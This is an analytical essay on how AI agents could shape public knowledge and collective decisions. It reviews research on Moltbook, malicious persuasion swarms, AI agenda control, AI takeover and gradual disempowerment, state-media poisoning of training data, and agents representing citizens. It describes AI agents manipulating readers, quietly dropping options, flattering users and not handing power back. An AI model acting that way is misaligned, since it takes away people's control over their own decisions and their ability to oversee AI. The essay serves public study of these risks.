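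Researchers disagree about how to describe Moltbook. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) treats it as a society of more than two million agents with no human users. This description is hard to accept because security researchers found that about 17,000 people controlled the 1.5 million agents then registered, and an investigation by the news site 404 Media found that people could post directly as any agent. Lewis (2026), in *Autoreflection*, studies three agents whose timing, in Lewis's view, rules out a human directing them. Lewis could be right about these three even if people heavily influenced other agents.

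Even the most regular agents followed human instructions of a kind. 10a Labs' *When Agents Talk* (2026) notes that people write the files that set an agent's beliefs, personality and posting habits. A personal agent on the town's forum would work in roughly the same way. A resident might write two sentences about her views and then leave the agent to post for months, without knowing which arguments it had read or repeated.

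10a Labs also used a language model to classify 228,684 posts from Moltbook's first weeks. The model labelled 18.3% of them harmful, including 12.9% it classed as manipulative for using fear, false authority or urgency to steer the reader. Another 1.5% were openly malicious, such as posts that encouraged agents to install untrusted software or hand over passwords. Staff checked about 400 posts by hand and disagreed with the model most often about the manipulative category, which 10a Labs says may be too broad. These figures measure what agents were exposed to, not whether the posts affected them.

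Moltbook is also weaker evidence of agents learning from one another than its size suggests, because most of its agents seldom held conversations. Li found that 93.8% of comments replied directly to a post rather than to another comment, and that when one agent commented on another's post, the second reciprocated only about 1% of the time.

### Swarms with a purpose

Schroeder, Cha and colleagues fear that someone will combine these effects deliberately. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (2025) defines a malicious swarm as a set of AI agents that have lasting identities and memories, coordinate towards a shared goal while varying what they write, adapt to responses, need little human oversight and can work across several platforms.

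They argue that one operator could run thousands of personas, which older campaigns needed paid staff to do. The personas would join different communities and learn how people there talk. Because each would write differently, software that looks for copied messages would often miss them. The swarm could then try many versions of a claim and spread whichever did best. In the invented town, a retired plumber, a young mother and a keen gardener might all say in the same month that they now support the reservoir, each for different reasons, although one company had created all three.

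Schroeder and colleagues argue that people adjust their opinions to what their peers seem to think, often more than to evidence, so a view that only appears to have majority support could come to have it. They point out that a crowd's average judgement is reliable only if its members judge independently. A swarm of AI agents would reduce that independence by adding voices that share one source and by leading real people to follow them.

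Schroeder and colleagues present these claims as conditional and acknowledge that people may instead become more sceptical of unverified posts or return to news outlets they can hold to account. Their example of an earlier campaign also gives grounds for doubt. In 2016, a Russian organisation ran a large influence operation on Twitter, but 1% of users saw 70% of its content, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues attribute this to the limits of human labour, which AI could remove. However, cheap labour doesn't remove the difficulty of getting people's attention, which also limits persuasion by a single chatbot.

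In a later paper, *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026), Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues say there is still no clear evidence that fully autonomous swarms are running influence operations at scale. They expect mixed teams to come first, with people supplying strategy and local knowledge while AI supplies volume and translation. They cite one state-backed campaign, more modest than a swarm, that published more articles after adopting AI, with no detectable loss of credibility in a survey experiment.

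### Text that comes back

An agent or its successors can also take the agent's earlier mistake for evidence. Suppose an agent wrongly posts on a forum that the town's pipes lose a third of their water. Another agent finds the post, writes a longer article based on it and cites the forum. When the first agent next searches for leakage figures, it finds the article and becomes more confident. Later, a developer may train a new model on both texts, and that model could then give the figure without searching.

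A false claim can also persist in an agent's own memory file. Lewis describes how the software most common on Moltbook stores an agent's memory and personality as text, which the agent rereads each time it starts up and can rewrite. Votes may add another feedback loop, since *The Moltbook Files* (2026) reports research in which agents shifted their posts towards the kinds that won approval.

Some publishers already seem to be writing for machines. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues describe the Pravda network, a pro-Kremlin operation that copies articles across hundreds of websites with poor layouts and few human visitors. They infer that its main audience is the software that gathers training data for language models. This is good evidence that the operators intend to influence the models, but it doesn't establish how much of the material any model has absorbed.

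A feedback loop does not always make things worse, either. Xu, Wu and Chang (2026), in *How Agents Represent Humans*, searched more than a million Moltbook posts for general claims about people. Most of the claims that judged people were about their competence, and most of those were unfavourable. Xu and colleagues worry that other agents will pick up such claims and repeat them. But the share of negative judgements stayed between about 40% and 46% in each ten-day period, with no sign of the steady rise one would expect from a strong feedback loop.

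*How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) models mathematically what happens when an AI system trains on a weighted average of people's beliefs and reports back to them. It builds on the DeGroot model, in which each person repeatedly replaces her belief with a weighted average of the beliefs of the people she listens to. Everyone begins with one noisy but unbiased estimate of some quantity, and no further evidence arrives. The paper compares the final consensus with the plain average of the original estimates, which is the best the group could have done.

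The danger comes from counting some estimates repeatedly. Suppose the town has a large group and a small one, and people mostly talk within their own group. The large group's estimates already carry too much weight because its members keep hearing them from one another. A system that updates quickly learns these distorted beliefs, reports them back and then trains on the beliefs that result. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that, above a certain speed of updating, no single way of weighting the training data improves learning across the whole range of plausible communities. If the system updates slowly enough, some weightings do.

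They also find that local systems improve learning in every community the model covers if each one learns from people who know about a particular subject, much as a local newspaper does. Replacing them with one system for everything makes learning worse on at least one subject. For the invented town, this favours a specialist water agent over a general one that also covers schools and parking. But the proof assumes that the specialist system learns from well-informed people, which may be hard to achieve in practice.

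### An averaging model

A simpler version of the DeGroot model shows how much influence agents can gain by reading one another. It is an illustration with invented numbers. All the people in the town share one belief, expressed as a number, and all the agents share another. In each round, people give weight w to the agents' belief and the rest to their own. Agents give weight a to agent-made material and the rest to what people believe:

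people's new belief = w × agents' belief + (1 − w) × people's belief

agents' new belief = a × agents' belief + (1 − a) × people's belief

The two beliefs gradually meet. Let s be the agents' share of the final consensus, meaning how much their starting belief counts towards it. The sum of s times the agents' belief and (1 − s) times the people's belief has to stay the same from round to round, because it equals the consensus they are heading for. After one round, the agents' old belief has a weight of sa + (1 − s)w in that sum. Setting this equal to s gives:

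s = w/(w + 1 − a)

Suppose people give agents a weight of 0.2. If agents give agent-made material a weight of 0.5, agents' share of the consensus is 0.29. That share rises to 0.67 if agents give such material a weight of 0.9, and to 0.95 if they give it 0.99. People give agents the same weight in all three cases, so a survey of how much people rely on AI would not detect the change.

A large share is harmful only if the agents start from something worse than what people already know. In the model by Acemoglu and colleagues, the AI system's first report is an average of people's original estimates. Slow updating preserves that early record, which can help correct the distortions that develop as people talk. Slow updating has no downside in the model because no new evidence arrives. In a drought, however, a town would need its agents to take account of this month's reservoir levels.

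Now add evidence and bias. Let the truth be 1. In each round, people give weight e to direct evidence of it, such as the engineer's report, while agents give weight g to a fixed bias with a value of 0. The remaining weight goes to what people already believe. Beliefs stop changing when:

people's belief = e + w × agents' belief + (1 − e − w) × people's belief

agents' belief = a × agents' belief + (1 − a − g) × people's belief

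The second equation makes the agents' belief equal to the people's belief multiplied by 1 − g/(1 − a). Putting that into the first gives:

people's belief = e/(e + wg/(1 − a))

With e at 0.1, w at 0.2 and g at 0.05, people's belief settles at 0.83 when a is 0.5. When a is 0.9, it settles at 0.50, halfway between the truth and the bias. The agents' direct bias is 5% in both cases, but agents that mostly read one another take in the bias again with each round of reading. When a is 0.9, little human belief comes in to dilute it.

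Here too, the result depends on the agents sharing a bias. If half of them leaned towards 0 and the other half towards 2, their errors would cancel and people would settle on the truth. In the model, they all lean the same way, as agents with similar training might.

The model also understates what agents can do, since it gives them no direct evidence. A real agent can open the engineer's report. If, with a at 0.9, the agents moved the remaining 5% of their weight from people's beliefs to the original evidence, people's belief would settle at 0.67 instead of 0.50. Whether agents can find the original depends partly on design and on tools that record where a claim came from.

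People also change whom they trust, but the model keeps its weights fixed. A resident might catch her agent in an error and halve its weight the next day, or she might never notice the error. The model treats everyone alike, which hides the small groups whose knowledge Acemoglu and colleagues found most at risk, such as the few households in the district with the leaking pipes. A single number poorly describes a claim like the one about leakage, which went wrong because an agent left out the district and the month. Finally, the model covers only what people believe. It leaves out how the town chooses between a reservoir, repairs and restrictions, and who drew up that list.

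## What can a public still decide when agents shape its options?

After residents form their beliefs about the water supply, the town still has to choose between a reservoir, repairs and restrictions. Residents could lose control of that choice even if everyone believed the truth about the pipes, because AI systems might hold some of the votes or an agent might decide which plans reach the council.

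*A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026), a report from the American research organisation RAND, proposes a way to measure losses of human agency. It uses social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups combine their members' preferences into one decision. The model centres on decisive coalitions, which are groups whose agreement is enough to fix a collective decision. A decisive coalition is minimal if losing any one member would stop it from being decisive. The three proposed metrics are how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are, and who belongs to them.

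### Who can carry a vote

On a council of five that decides by majority, any three members can carry a vote. That makes ten minimal coalitions, and on an ordinary council all ten consist of people. If AI systems take over two of the seats, the ten coalitions look like this:

| Members of the coalition | Number of coalitions |
|---|---|
| Three people | 1 |
| Two people and one AI system | 6 |
| One person and two AI systems | 3 |

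People still hold most of the seats, but only one of the ten coalitions can now decide anything without an AI system's vote.

According to Moon and Boudreaux, AI reduces human agency in three ways, and this example combines two of them. One is human disenfranchisement, in which fewer people hold decision-making roles. The other is AI enfranchisement, in which AI systems gain decision-making power, changing who belongs to the decisive groups.

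A council can lose human decision-makers or become more dependent on AI votes, and either can happen without the other. Suppose a council of five people decides by majority. If two retire and nobody replaces them, any two of the remaining three can decide. Fewer people have a say, but every majority is still all human. If the council instead keeps its five people and adds two AI members, nobody loses a seat, but a majority now takes four votes instead of three. Only five of the 35 possible four-member majorities are all human, and people who want to act without the AI members need four of the five human votes.

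Counting coalitions doesn't show how often each one forms. Suppose the two AI systems on the council with three people run on the same model and always vote together. They lose only when all three people vote against them. If each person voted by tossing a coin, that would happen one time in eight, so the AI pair would be on the winning side seven times in eight. If all five members were people tossing coins, each would be on the winning side eleven times in sixteen. Two human allies who always voted together would win as often as the AI pair, but residents could question them at a public meeting and vote them out.

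A councillor who adopts whatever her AI agent recommends has in effect given it her vote, even though few towns are likely to give software a formal one. Two councillors who use the same product may vote together without knowing why. Anyone measuring coalitions could not detect this from the council's membership list and would have to study how members reach their decisions.

In the model's formal end state, a single minimal coalition is decisive for all choices. This describes rule by machines, but also a town where one human mayor decides everything, or a council that requires unanimity, where the only minimal coalition is the full membership. The number of coalitions therefore means little unless we also know their size and members.

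In the RAND interview *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux describes an end state in which AI systems are in control and gives three reasons people might never recover from it. The systems would have to give power back, and they might not. People might no longer have the skills to take over. Removing AI from so many decision-making bodies would be costly and complex.

### Choosing the winner without voting

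The remaining route Moon and Boudreaux describe is AI agenda control, in which an AI decides which options reach the people choosing but takes no part in the choice. Setting the order in which people vote on the options can have a similar effect.

Suppose the council leaves the water decision to a committee of three. Call the reservoir A, the repairs B and the restrictions C. One member ranks them ABC, from best to worst, another ranks them BCA, and the third ranks them CAB. The committee votes between two options, then between the winner and the remaining option. A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each by two votes to one, so the result depends on which pair the committee votes on first.

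| First vote | Winner | Final vote | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | A | A against C | C (restrictions) |
| B against C | B | B against A | A (reservoir) |
| C against A | C | C against B | B (repairs) |

Whoever sets the order can pick the winner without casting a vote or misleading anyone.

Members who know one another's rankings could try to resist by looking ahead. When A meets B first, the member who ranks the plans ABC can see that the reservoir would then lose to restrictions, her last choice. If she votes for repairs at the start instead, repairs win. But if every member looks ahead, the three orders in the table produce B, C and A, so the person who sets the order can still get any result.

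This trick works only when the rankings form a cycle. If each of the three members were equally likely to hold any of the six possible rankings, a cycle would occur in 12 of 216 cases, or about 6%. In all other cases, one option would beat both of its rivals and win regardless of the voting order.

Leaving an option out works much more often. Suppose most councillors prefer repairs to either a reservoir or restrictions. The council's agent reads forty proposals and passes on only the two it rates most highly, the reservoir and the restrictions. The most popular plan loses, even though every councillor votes freely. This can happen without anyone intending it. For example, the agent might drop the repairs proposal because it is only two pages long and has no cost estimate.

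If no plan can win unless the agent first puts it on the list, three councillors can't adopt the repairs by themselves, even though the council is fully human and all ten of its three-member coalitions seem intact. Every coalition that could adopt the repairs must also include the agent, so none is all human. If any councillor can add a plan at the meeting, three are enough again, provided one of them has heard of the repairs.

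### Editors, parties and platforms

People have long relied on others to narrow their options. Editors choose which plans to cover, parties choose candidates, and clerks draft council agendas. Social media platforms already use software to rank political posts. Agenda control by AI might be a familiar problem in a new form. Whether it is worse depends on how fast and how widely it operates, how visible it is, and whether anyone can be held accountable for it.

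A clerk might take a week to shortlist forty proposals, which gives councillors time to ask what she is leaving out. An agent could do the job in a minute and revise the list after every new post on the forum. That speed would be useful in an emergency, but the council might be tempted to decide just as quickly. Boudreaux suggests tracking how much time people have to make decisions.

A local editor influences one town, and political parties face rivals who want to put other options forward. If thousands of councils used agents built on the same model, a tendency in that model to drop short proposals could affect all of them at once. Large platforms already operate on this scale, but they mostly rank what other people have posted. A council's agent might write the official list of choices.

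Visibility is a clearer difference. Everyone in town can see the same front page, and a party has to tell voters who its candidates are. Boudreaux says agenda control by AI would be "practically invisible", because people wouldn't know about the options it had excluded. The Stimson Center's *Don't Tread on Me* warns that without legal safeguards, AI makes power "illegible to the public". Existing forms of agenda control can also be hidden, since party leaders make deals in private and people don't see each other's social media feeds. But if each of the five councillors used a personal agent, they might arrive at a meeting with different lists of options and not realise it.

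When a newspaper ignores a popular plan, residents know whom to complain to, and a party that ignores one may lose the next election. If an AI agent omits such a plan, the company that built the agent, the official who wrote its instructions and the councillor who relied on it could all blame one another.

In one respect, an agent is easier to hold to account than a human editor. An auditor could give it the same forty proposals a hundred times, changing one detail each time, to find out whether it leaves out repairs when they come from a residents' group instead of an engineering firm. A human editor couldn't read the proposals afresh each time. The test requires access to the agent, which the company running it might refuse.

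The objection that there is nothing new about agents shaping the public's options is weak if the comparison is with newspapers and political parties, which are easier to see and to hold responsible. It is stronger if the comparison is with platforms, though that is not very reassuring to people who think platforms already have too much power over public debate.

### Gradual disempowerment

A town that lost control of one shortlist could take it back at the next meeting, but Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* that small losses of influence could accumulate across the economy, culture and the state until people could no longer reverse them. They contrast this "gradual disempowerment" with the more familiar scenario of hostile AI systems abruptly seizing control.

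Their argument begins with why these large systems serve people at all. People deliberately exert some control over them by voting and choosing what to buy, but the systems also depend on human work. A government that needs taxpayers, clerks and soldiers has a practical reason to keep its citizens healthy and reasonably content. If AI does this work better or more cheaply, that reason weakens, and competition pushes companies and governments to hand over more of the work to AI.

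Culture could change in a similar way. In the past, ideas that left their followers unable to work or feed themselves tended to die out. If AI systems produced most of the culture and did most of the work, harmful ideas could last longer. The three domains could also reinforce one another. For example, a belief that AI should have more power could lead to laws that grant it, which would give AI systems more influence over what people believe. Kulveit and colleagues think that if people permanently lost influence worldwide, they could eventually go extinct, because they need substantial resources to flourish.

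*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the paper, argues that the convincing accounts of gradual disempowerment really describe a different danger, either misaligned AI, which pursues aims people did not want it to have, or the concentration of power among a few people. Even if nobody earned wages, some people would still own capital and could have AI invest it for them, and governments could tax any money AI systems earned. The result might be extreme inequality, but some people would remain in charge.

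It is also unclear, according to the notes, how the leaders of a few governments and AI companies could lose power without noticing. If their AI were aligned, they would have truthful assistants to warn them and a strong reason to cooperate. The notes include one person's rough guess, unsupported by any calculation, that all humans losing power despite technically aligned AI is about ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

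Kulveit replied in the comment thread *Also very rough response* that people can keep formal power after losing real power. Britain's tax authority, His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, descends from bodies that collected customs for the king in about the thirteenth century. Kings once had a large say in those taxes and could spend the money. Officials still collect taxes in the king's name, but he no longer controls them. Kulveit expects that a government's AI would likewise serve the institution, while the people nominally in charge approved whatever the AI proposed.

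Another commenter objected that English kings did not lose power quietly. Charles I was executed after fighting Parliament, and opponents later overthrew James II. A commenter also said that most of the best writers were commoners, and that some persuaded aristocrats that ordinary people deserved more power. British history supports Kulveit's claim that a title can outlast the power it once carried, but it gives much less support to the idea that rulers fail to notice they are losing power.

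*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that people with money would reject culture that harmed them, and that others would copy those who were flourishing. Kulveit answers that culture shapes what people want, so whoever produces most of it also influences the demand. The persuasion experiments give this reply only limited support, because most of the effects faded and no experiment has exposed people to years of culture made mainly by AI.

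The notes also discuss whether handing decisions to AI would be a loss, since people can be selfish and incompetent and aligned AI might govern better. Kulveit asks whom the AI would be aligned with. If it served the state as an institution, officials might have nothing left to decide, and if it served the president personally, a republic could become a dictatorship. On Pettit's account of domination, a public that can't contest the power it lives under is unfree, however well that power treats it.

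*Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) makes a sociological criticism of Kulveit and colleagues, arguing that they consider only feedback that makes the problem worse, while people also interpret what is happening to them, organise and fight back. Jedlička borrows the historian Alex Roland's image of technology opening a door that people must still decide to walk through. This is a good reason to doubt that people will slide smoothly into powerlessness, but not to expect a safe outcome, since Jedlička thinks the mere expectation of very powerful AI could seriously disrupt society. To resist, people also need to know what they are losing, which is difficult when an agent has already removed an option from the list.

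*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* accepts that most people might lose influence while a few owners and officials keep theirs. That is a large concession from the critics if the public wants to govern itself. A resident with no say over the reservoir would take little comfort in learning that a person, perhaps at the company that owns the agents, had made the decision.

### Noticing in time

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* also argues that a gradual problem gives people time to understand it and respond, perhaps with help from AI. That time helps only if someone notices the problem while it can still be reversed. Boudreaux warns that each decision to delegate may be reasonable, but millions of them together could leave nobody really deciding anything.

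He suggests tracking how often people override an AI recommendation, how much time they have to decide, and how many kinds of decision the AI handles. The override rate is hard to interpret, because councillors who never reject a recommendation may have an excellent agent or may have stopped evaluating its advice. An auditor could tell which by planting a few bad recommendations, much as Shaw and Nave did with wrong answers to puzzles.

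Developers already test new models for dangerous abilities, such as help with cyberattacks. Moon and Boudreaux recommend adding agency evaluations, which would measure whether a system reduces the number of people in decisive coalitions, influences outcomes or shapes which options reach human decision-makers. RAND reported in June 2026 that Boudreaux and his colleagues were developing "agency audits" for this purpose, which would examine how each new model might affect human decision-making where people use it. Examining models in context suits the problem well because the same summarising agent may be harmless in a household and very powerful in a council office.

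Moon and Boudreaux also want policymakers to consider minimum levels of human participation in high-stakes areas, including democratic government, military operations and critical infrastructure. On the council with two AI members, such a threshold might require at least two human votes for any decision. The three coalitions of one person and two AI systems could then no longer pass a decision, leaving seven coalitions that could. But the council would occasionally deadlock, when the AI systems and one councillor wanted a plan that the other two opposed.

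A threshold of this kind would protect votes but not the list of options. If the agent had removed the repairs from that list, two human votes for the reservoir would be weak evidence of what people wanted. A threshold would also do little if councillors simply followed their agents' advice.

Moon and Boudreaux also recommend that organisations track who belongs to decisive coalitions over the years, and assess whether they could restore human decision-making if they needed to. To be able to restore it, they would need to keep the necessary expertise, records and forums for discussion. A council could test itself by preparing one decision a year without its agent, which would show before an emergency whether anyone on the staff could still compare forty proposals.

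### Agents that speak for people

So far the agents have taken influence away from people, but they could also bring more people into a decision. The resident has never spoken at a council meeting, because meetings are held while she is putting her children to bed. Even well-run public discussions reach very few people. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (Enríquez, Pei and Pentland, 2026) reports that citizens' assemblies typically have 50 to 200 members. Open consultations can accept comments from everyone, but participants seldom respond to one another, and officials struggle to find the useful points among many repetitive submissions.

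Carnegie Council's *An Ethical Grey Zone* (2024) distinguishes between agents that support, join or replace a discussion among people. Enríquez and colleagues favour the supporting role, in which AI prompts people to reflect, summarises thousands of contributions and keeps discussions civil, but stays out of formal decisions. Even in this role, an agent could control the agenda. Carnegie Council warns that it might misrepresent people's views in its summary or leave out points that require action. Enríquez and colleagues add that language models' summaries often underrepresent minority views.

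The Habermas Machine, which Tessler and colleagues introduced in 2024, is an early example of AI that supports group discussion. Participants give their opinions, the system drafts statements that the group might accept, and participants criticise the drafts. Participants often preferred its statements to those of human mediators. The system makes it easier for a group to find common ground, but people still have to supply every opinion and criticism.

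In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026), most of them at Google DeepMind, tested agents that take over more of the work. They asked 746 Americans to help divide a budget among four priorities in AI safety, such as limits on government surveillance and consent for the use of personal data. Each participant tried three processes in random order. In one, she joined a discussion with four AI agents that played invented people. In another, an agent interviewed her and then spoke for her in such a discussion. In the third, a single AI system interviewed her and wrote the budget without any discussion.

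People liked speaking for themselves best. On a scale from 1 to 10, they gave direct discussion an average of 7.6, representation by an agent 6.9, and the single AI system 6.1. They rated direct discussion and representation by an agent about equally fair, and both fairer than the single system.

Anthis and colleagues report that representation by an agent closed 68% of the gap in satisfaction between a private interview with one AI system and direct discussion, and 82% of the gap in fairness. The 68% figure comes from a questionnaire that participants completed after each process. On the 10-point scale, the agents closed 0.8 points of a 1.5-point gap, or about 53%. In ratings given during the processes, they closed about 40%. Representation by an agent did better than the private interview on every measure, but the share of the benefit of taking part that it preserved varied by measure.

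"Direct discussion" also meant talking to machines, and some participants found it hard to keep up with them. Opinions split evenly when participants were asked to compare representation by an agent with a discussion among humans, but the question was hypothetical because nobody in the experiment had held a discussion with other people.

Participants generally agreed that their agents had represented them accurately, but one wrote that "it felt like I had no agency in the discussion", and another felt that the other agents had "steamrolled" theirs. How accurate participants judged their agents to be explained almost none of their preference for speaking directly. People who want to take part themselves may not be satisfied with an agent that represents them accurately.

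It also matters whether agents give everyone an equal say. Anthis and colleagues ran nearly 6,000 budget discussions in which agents represented simulated people. They measured an agent's influence by how close the final budget came to the one its owner wanted. Agents had more influence when they spoke later, or when their owners told them to write longer messages, cooperate less or ask for specific amounts. Of the five models tested, agents using Claude Opus 5 had the most influence and those using Mistral Large had the least.

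In the town, a resident who told her agent to be stubborn and long-winded might therefore get more of what she wanted than a polite neighbour. If everyone discovered this, the discussion could become a contest of stubbornness. About 80% of participants were moderately or extremely worried that people could manipulate the outcome this way. Anthis and colleagues suggest limiting how often each agent can speak, but they have not tested whether this would make influence more equal.

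Social choice theory offers some ways to judge such a system. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) proposes treating a deployed AI system as a social choice function, a rule that turns people's preferences into a collective decision, and testing it against established criteria. One common criterion, anonymity, requires that the result stay the same if two people swap preferences. The agents would fail this test if the resident's model had more influence than her neighbour's.

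A separate "Policy Writer" agent also controlled the agenda in the experiment. It drafted the budget after each round, and the other agents responded to its draft. The researchers gave it neutral instructions, but it still chose which compromise they discussed next. Giving each household in the town its own agent would not remove this power, so residents would have reason to examine the agent that wrote the drafts as well as their own.

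Enríquez and colleagues argue that people must take part in discussion themselves to get some of its benefits, including greater empathy and changes of mind. In the experiment, participants changed their preferred budgets by an average of 15.4 percentage points when they spoke for themselves and 13.9 when agents spoke for them, which only slightly supports the argument. But even those who spoke for themselves were talking to machines, so the experiment can't show what residents would lose if they sent agents instead of arguing with their neighbours.

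## Does it matter who controls the agents?

Suppose every household in the town has an agent that represents it accurately. The company that runs each agent can still change what it selects and how it words its summaries. On Pettit's account, that power is domination even if the company never abuses it. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A person is unfree in a choice to the extent that someone else can interfere in it at will.
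2. Anyone who can deliberately distort what she knows about her options can interfere in her choice.
3. If her knowledge reaches her through an agent, the agent's maker can distort it at will.
4. So she is unfree in the choices that rest on that knowledge, even if the maker never distorts anything.

Pettit counted manipulation as interference, so he could accept the claim about distorting knowledge. But he meant deliberate acts, or at least acts for which someone is responsible, so a maker does not interfere with the resident when its agent accidentally leaves out a date. The conclusion is also a matter of degree, because a company that supplies one of her six sources has little power over her.

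Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar (2025), in *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents*, reach a similar conclusion about go-betweens, which deal with both sides rather than representing one, as a lawyer does. They argue that when two parties depend on dealing with each other and can do so only through a self-interested go-between, the go-between has arbitrary power over them. They concede that few people feel this as a serious loss of freedom on today's platforms, where the rules are easy to follow, but they expect that to change if one agent comes to mediate almost everything a person does online.

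Someone who is treated well and feels no loss could still be called unfree, because her good treatment would depend on the company's goodwill, which could end with a new owner or an advertising contract. A sceptic could call that an odd use of the word. A stronger objection is that the company can't distort things at will, because its users would leave or switch to a rival.

### Can she switch?

If the resident could switch to an equally good agent in a minute, and always knew when she should, a company that slanted her summaries would lose her at once. That threat would force it to respect her interests, as Pettit requires.

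In practice, switching agents costs something and she will miss some of the slant. She leaves only when the harm she notices is greater than the cost of switching, c. If she notices a share p of the harm, the company can do her harm worth up to c/p before it loses her. If switching costs her the equivalent of £50 and she notices a fifth of the harm, that limit is £250. If switching costs only £5 but she notices a hundredth of the harm, the limit is £500. Easy switching therefore protects her well against harm she is likely to notice, such as a booking on the wrong train, but poorly against harm she is likely to miss, such as an agent never mentioning a government grant for repairing the pipes.

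Switching agents may also become harder. Von Thun, writing in November 2026, argues that people can swap one chatbot for another fairly easily, but will find it much harder to leave an agent that has learned their preferences and works through their bank, calendar and email. A new agent would have to learn all this again. *AI agents*, a July 2026 opinion from France's competition regulator, the Autorité de la concurrence, says the histories agents keep make their services more personal but also make switching costly and difficult. How much harder switching will be is still uncertain, since the main consumer agents are only months old.

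The resident's phone may also limit her choice of assistant. Scott Morton (2026), in *Artificial-intelligence competition in Europe*, notes that most people carry one phone, so an assistant that works badly on it is hardly a realistic choice. On Google's Android system, holding down the home button brings up Google's own tools. Only one assistant at a time can use the system's central store of data from other apps, so a rival the resident installs might be unable to read her calendar. Only Gemini can use the built-in channels for acting inside those apps.

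### Does competition discipline the makers?

Competition can protect even people who never switch providers. A shop that fears losing its careful customers keeps its prices down, and careless customers pay the same prices. This works less well for personal agents, because an agent can record which users open the documents it summarizes. A company could give those users fair summaries and slant everyone else's.

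Von Thun doubts that the competition will last. He points out that the largest firms already build their agents into everyday products: Google puts Gemini in its search engine and Android phones, Meta puts Muse in WhatsApp and Instagram, and Microsoft puts Copilot in Office. He says they are also restricting rivals' access to these products and buying potential challengers. The Autorité de la concurrence found that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic together hold more than 84% of the market, though its definition of agents is so broad that the figure probably covers chatbots too. In its view, a newcomer can enter fairly cheaply by building on someone else's model, but then struggles to reach users the large firms already have.

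Companies can also keep agents off their websites. *The Corner Newsletter* (FitzGerald, 2026) describes a lawsuit in which Amazon is trying to stop the AI company Perplexity's agents from using its site. *Qui pilote les agents ?* (Guillaud, 2026) reports that Amazon blocked Muse when Meta launched it. Amazon has its own shopping agent, which it can steer towards products it wants to promote.

Goldstein and Salib (2026) are more optimistic in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*. They accept that training the best model is very expensive, but argue that matching it six months later is cheap. GPT-4 cost OpenAI more than $100 million to train. In late 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported training a better model for just over $5 million, although critics note that this figure leaves out the cost of the research behind it. Goldstein and Salib cite an estimate that the cost of training a model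 to a given standard halves every eight months. They also doubt that a large user base gives a company a lasting lead, because progress now depends less on user data than on building virtual environments in which models practise hard problems. Google invented the design behind modern language models, but OpenAI and Anthropic overtook it.

These views conflict less than they seem to. Goldstein and Salib analyse the market for general-purpose models and set aside firms that own several layers of the business. Von Thun agrees that models are becoming interchangeable, and thinks this is why companies want agents that are hard to leave. Someone could build an agent as good as last spring's Gemini and still be unable to make it the one that opens when people press their phone's home button.

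Von Thun directs the European arm of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies. He concedes that the market for agents is still competitive, so his case is a forecast. The best evidence against it is that two of the three leading companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, became leaders without owning a phone operating system or a major search engine.

Even fierce competition mainly rewards what users notice and like. Claude users tended to rate conversations higher when those conversations risked disempowering them, so a company could win customers with an agent that flatters them. Competition should do more to lower prices and prevent failed bookings than to restore a paragraph missing from a Friday summary. A weaker version of the domination argument therefore still holds. The company can't do whatever it likes, but it has more room to distort what the resident knows than to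 give her visibly bad service.

### Influence without ownership

People who neither own nor run an agent can also influence it. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) uses six linked studies, five of them about China, to investigate whether governments that control their country's media affect what chatbots say.

The researchers began with nearly 730,000 articles that the Chinese state had scripted or selected. Some were newspaper articles that followed a government script, and others came from an app that teaches Xi Jinping's ideas. The researchers then searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open collection of web text for training language models, for long passages with the same wording. About 3.1 million documents (1.64%) matched, roughly 41 times the number from Chinese-language Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned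 particular political leaders or institutions, the share ranged from about 3% to 24%. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so most of the text had spread elsewhere before it reached the collection.

Companies don't publish what they train their commercial models on, so the researchers tested what the models had memorised. They gave each model the first ten words of distinctive 20-word phrases from the state's articles. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of these phrases, a rate at least as high as for common phrases from the Chinese web.

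Waight and colleagues tested whether such text changes a model's answers by further training Llama 2, an open model from Meta originally trained on little Chinese text. After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave answers in Chinese that were more favourable to China's government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. Ordinary Chinese web text and unscripted state news had weaker effects. When the researchers asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy, the original model answered that it was, but a version trained on 64,000 scripted articles answered that China is a democratic country.

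They then asked commercial chatbots the same political questions in Chinese and in English. Nine research assistants compared unlabelled pairs of answers from GPT-3.5, translated into one language. They judged the answer to the Chinese question more favourable to China's government 75.3% of the time. For questions that had nothing to do with China, they chose it about half the time, as expected from chance. When a language model did the judging, the figures ranged from 68.8% for Claude Sonnet to 88.2% for the larger Claude Opus. The pattern also held for questions from real users.

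The last study covered 37 countries, each home to at least 70% of the speakers of its language. Chatbots tended to portray the government more favourably in the national language than in English in countries with less press freedom. In the countries with the freest press, the portrayals differed little or were slightly less favourable in the national language.

The comparison between countries is a correlation, and people who write in Chinese may view China more favourably for reasons unrelated to the state. The Llama experiment makes that a less likely explanation for the whole pattern, because scripted news had a stronger effect than other Chinese text. But nobody outside the companies knows how closely the experiment resembles commercial training. The figures show which answer was more favourable, but not by how much or whether it was false. The main tests used older models, though the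 researchers report replicating three of the studies with newer ones.

The effect may be larger in languages with less text online. According to *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026), which introduces a collection of 118 million state media articles, state media makes up as much as 17.8% of web data in Uyghur. State outlets often publish for free, while independent ones increasingly protect their work. Global Voices, a non-profit news site, had to block traffic from whole countries after bots copying its articles knocked it offline, according to an article in Prospect.

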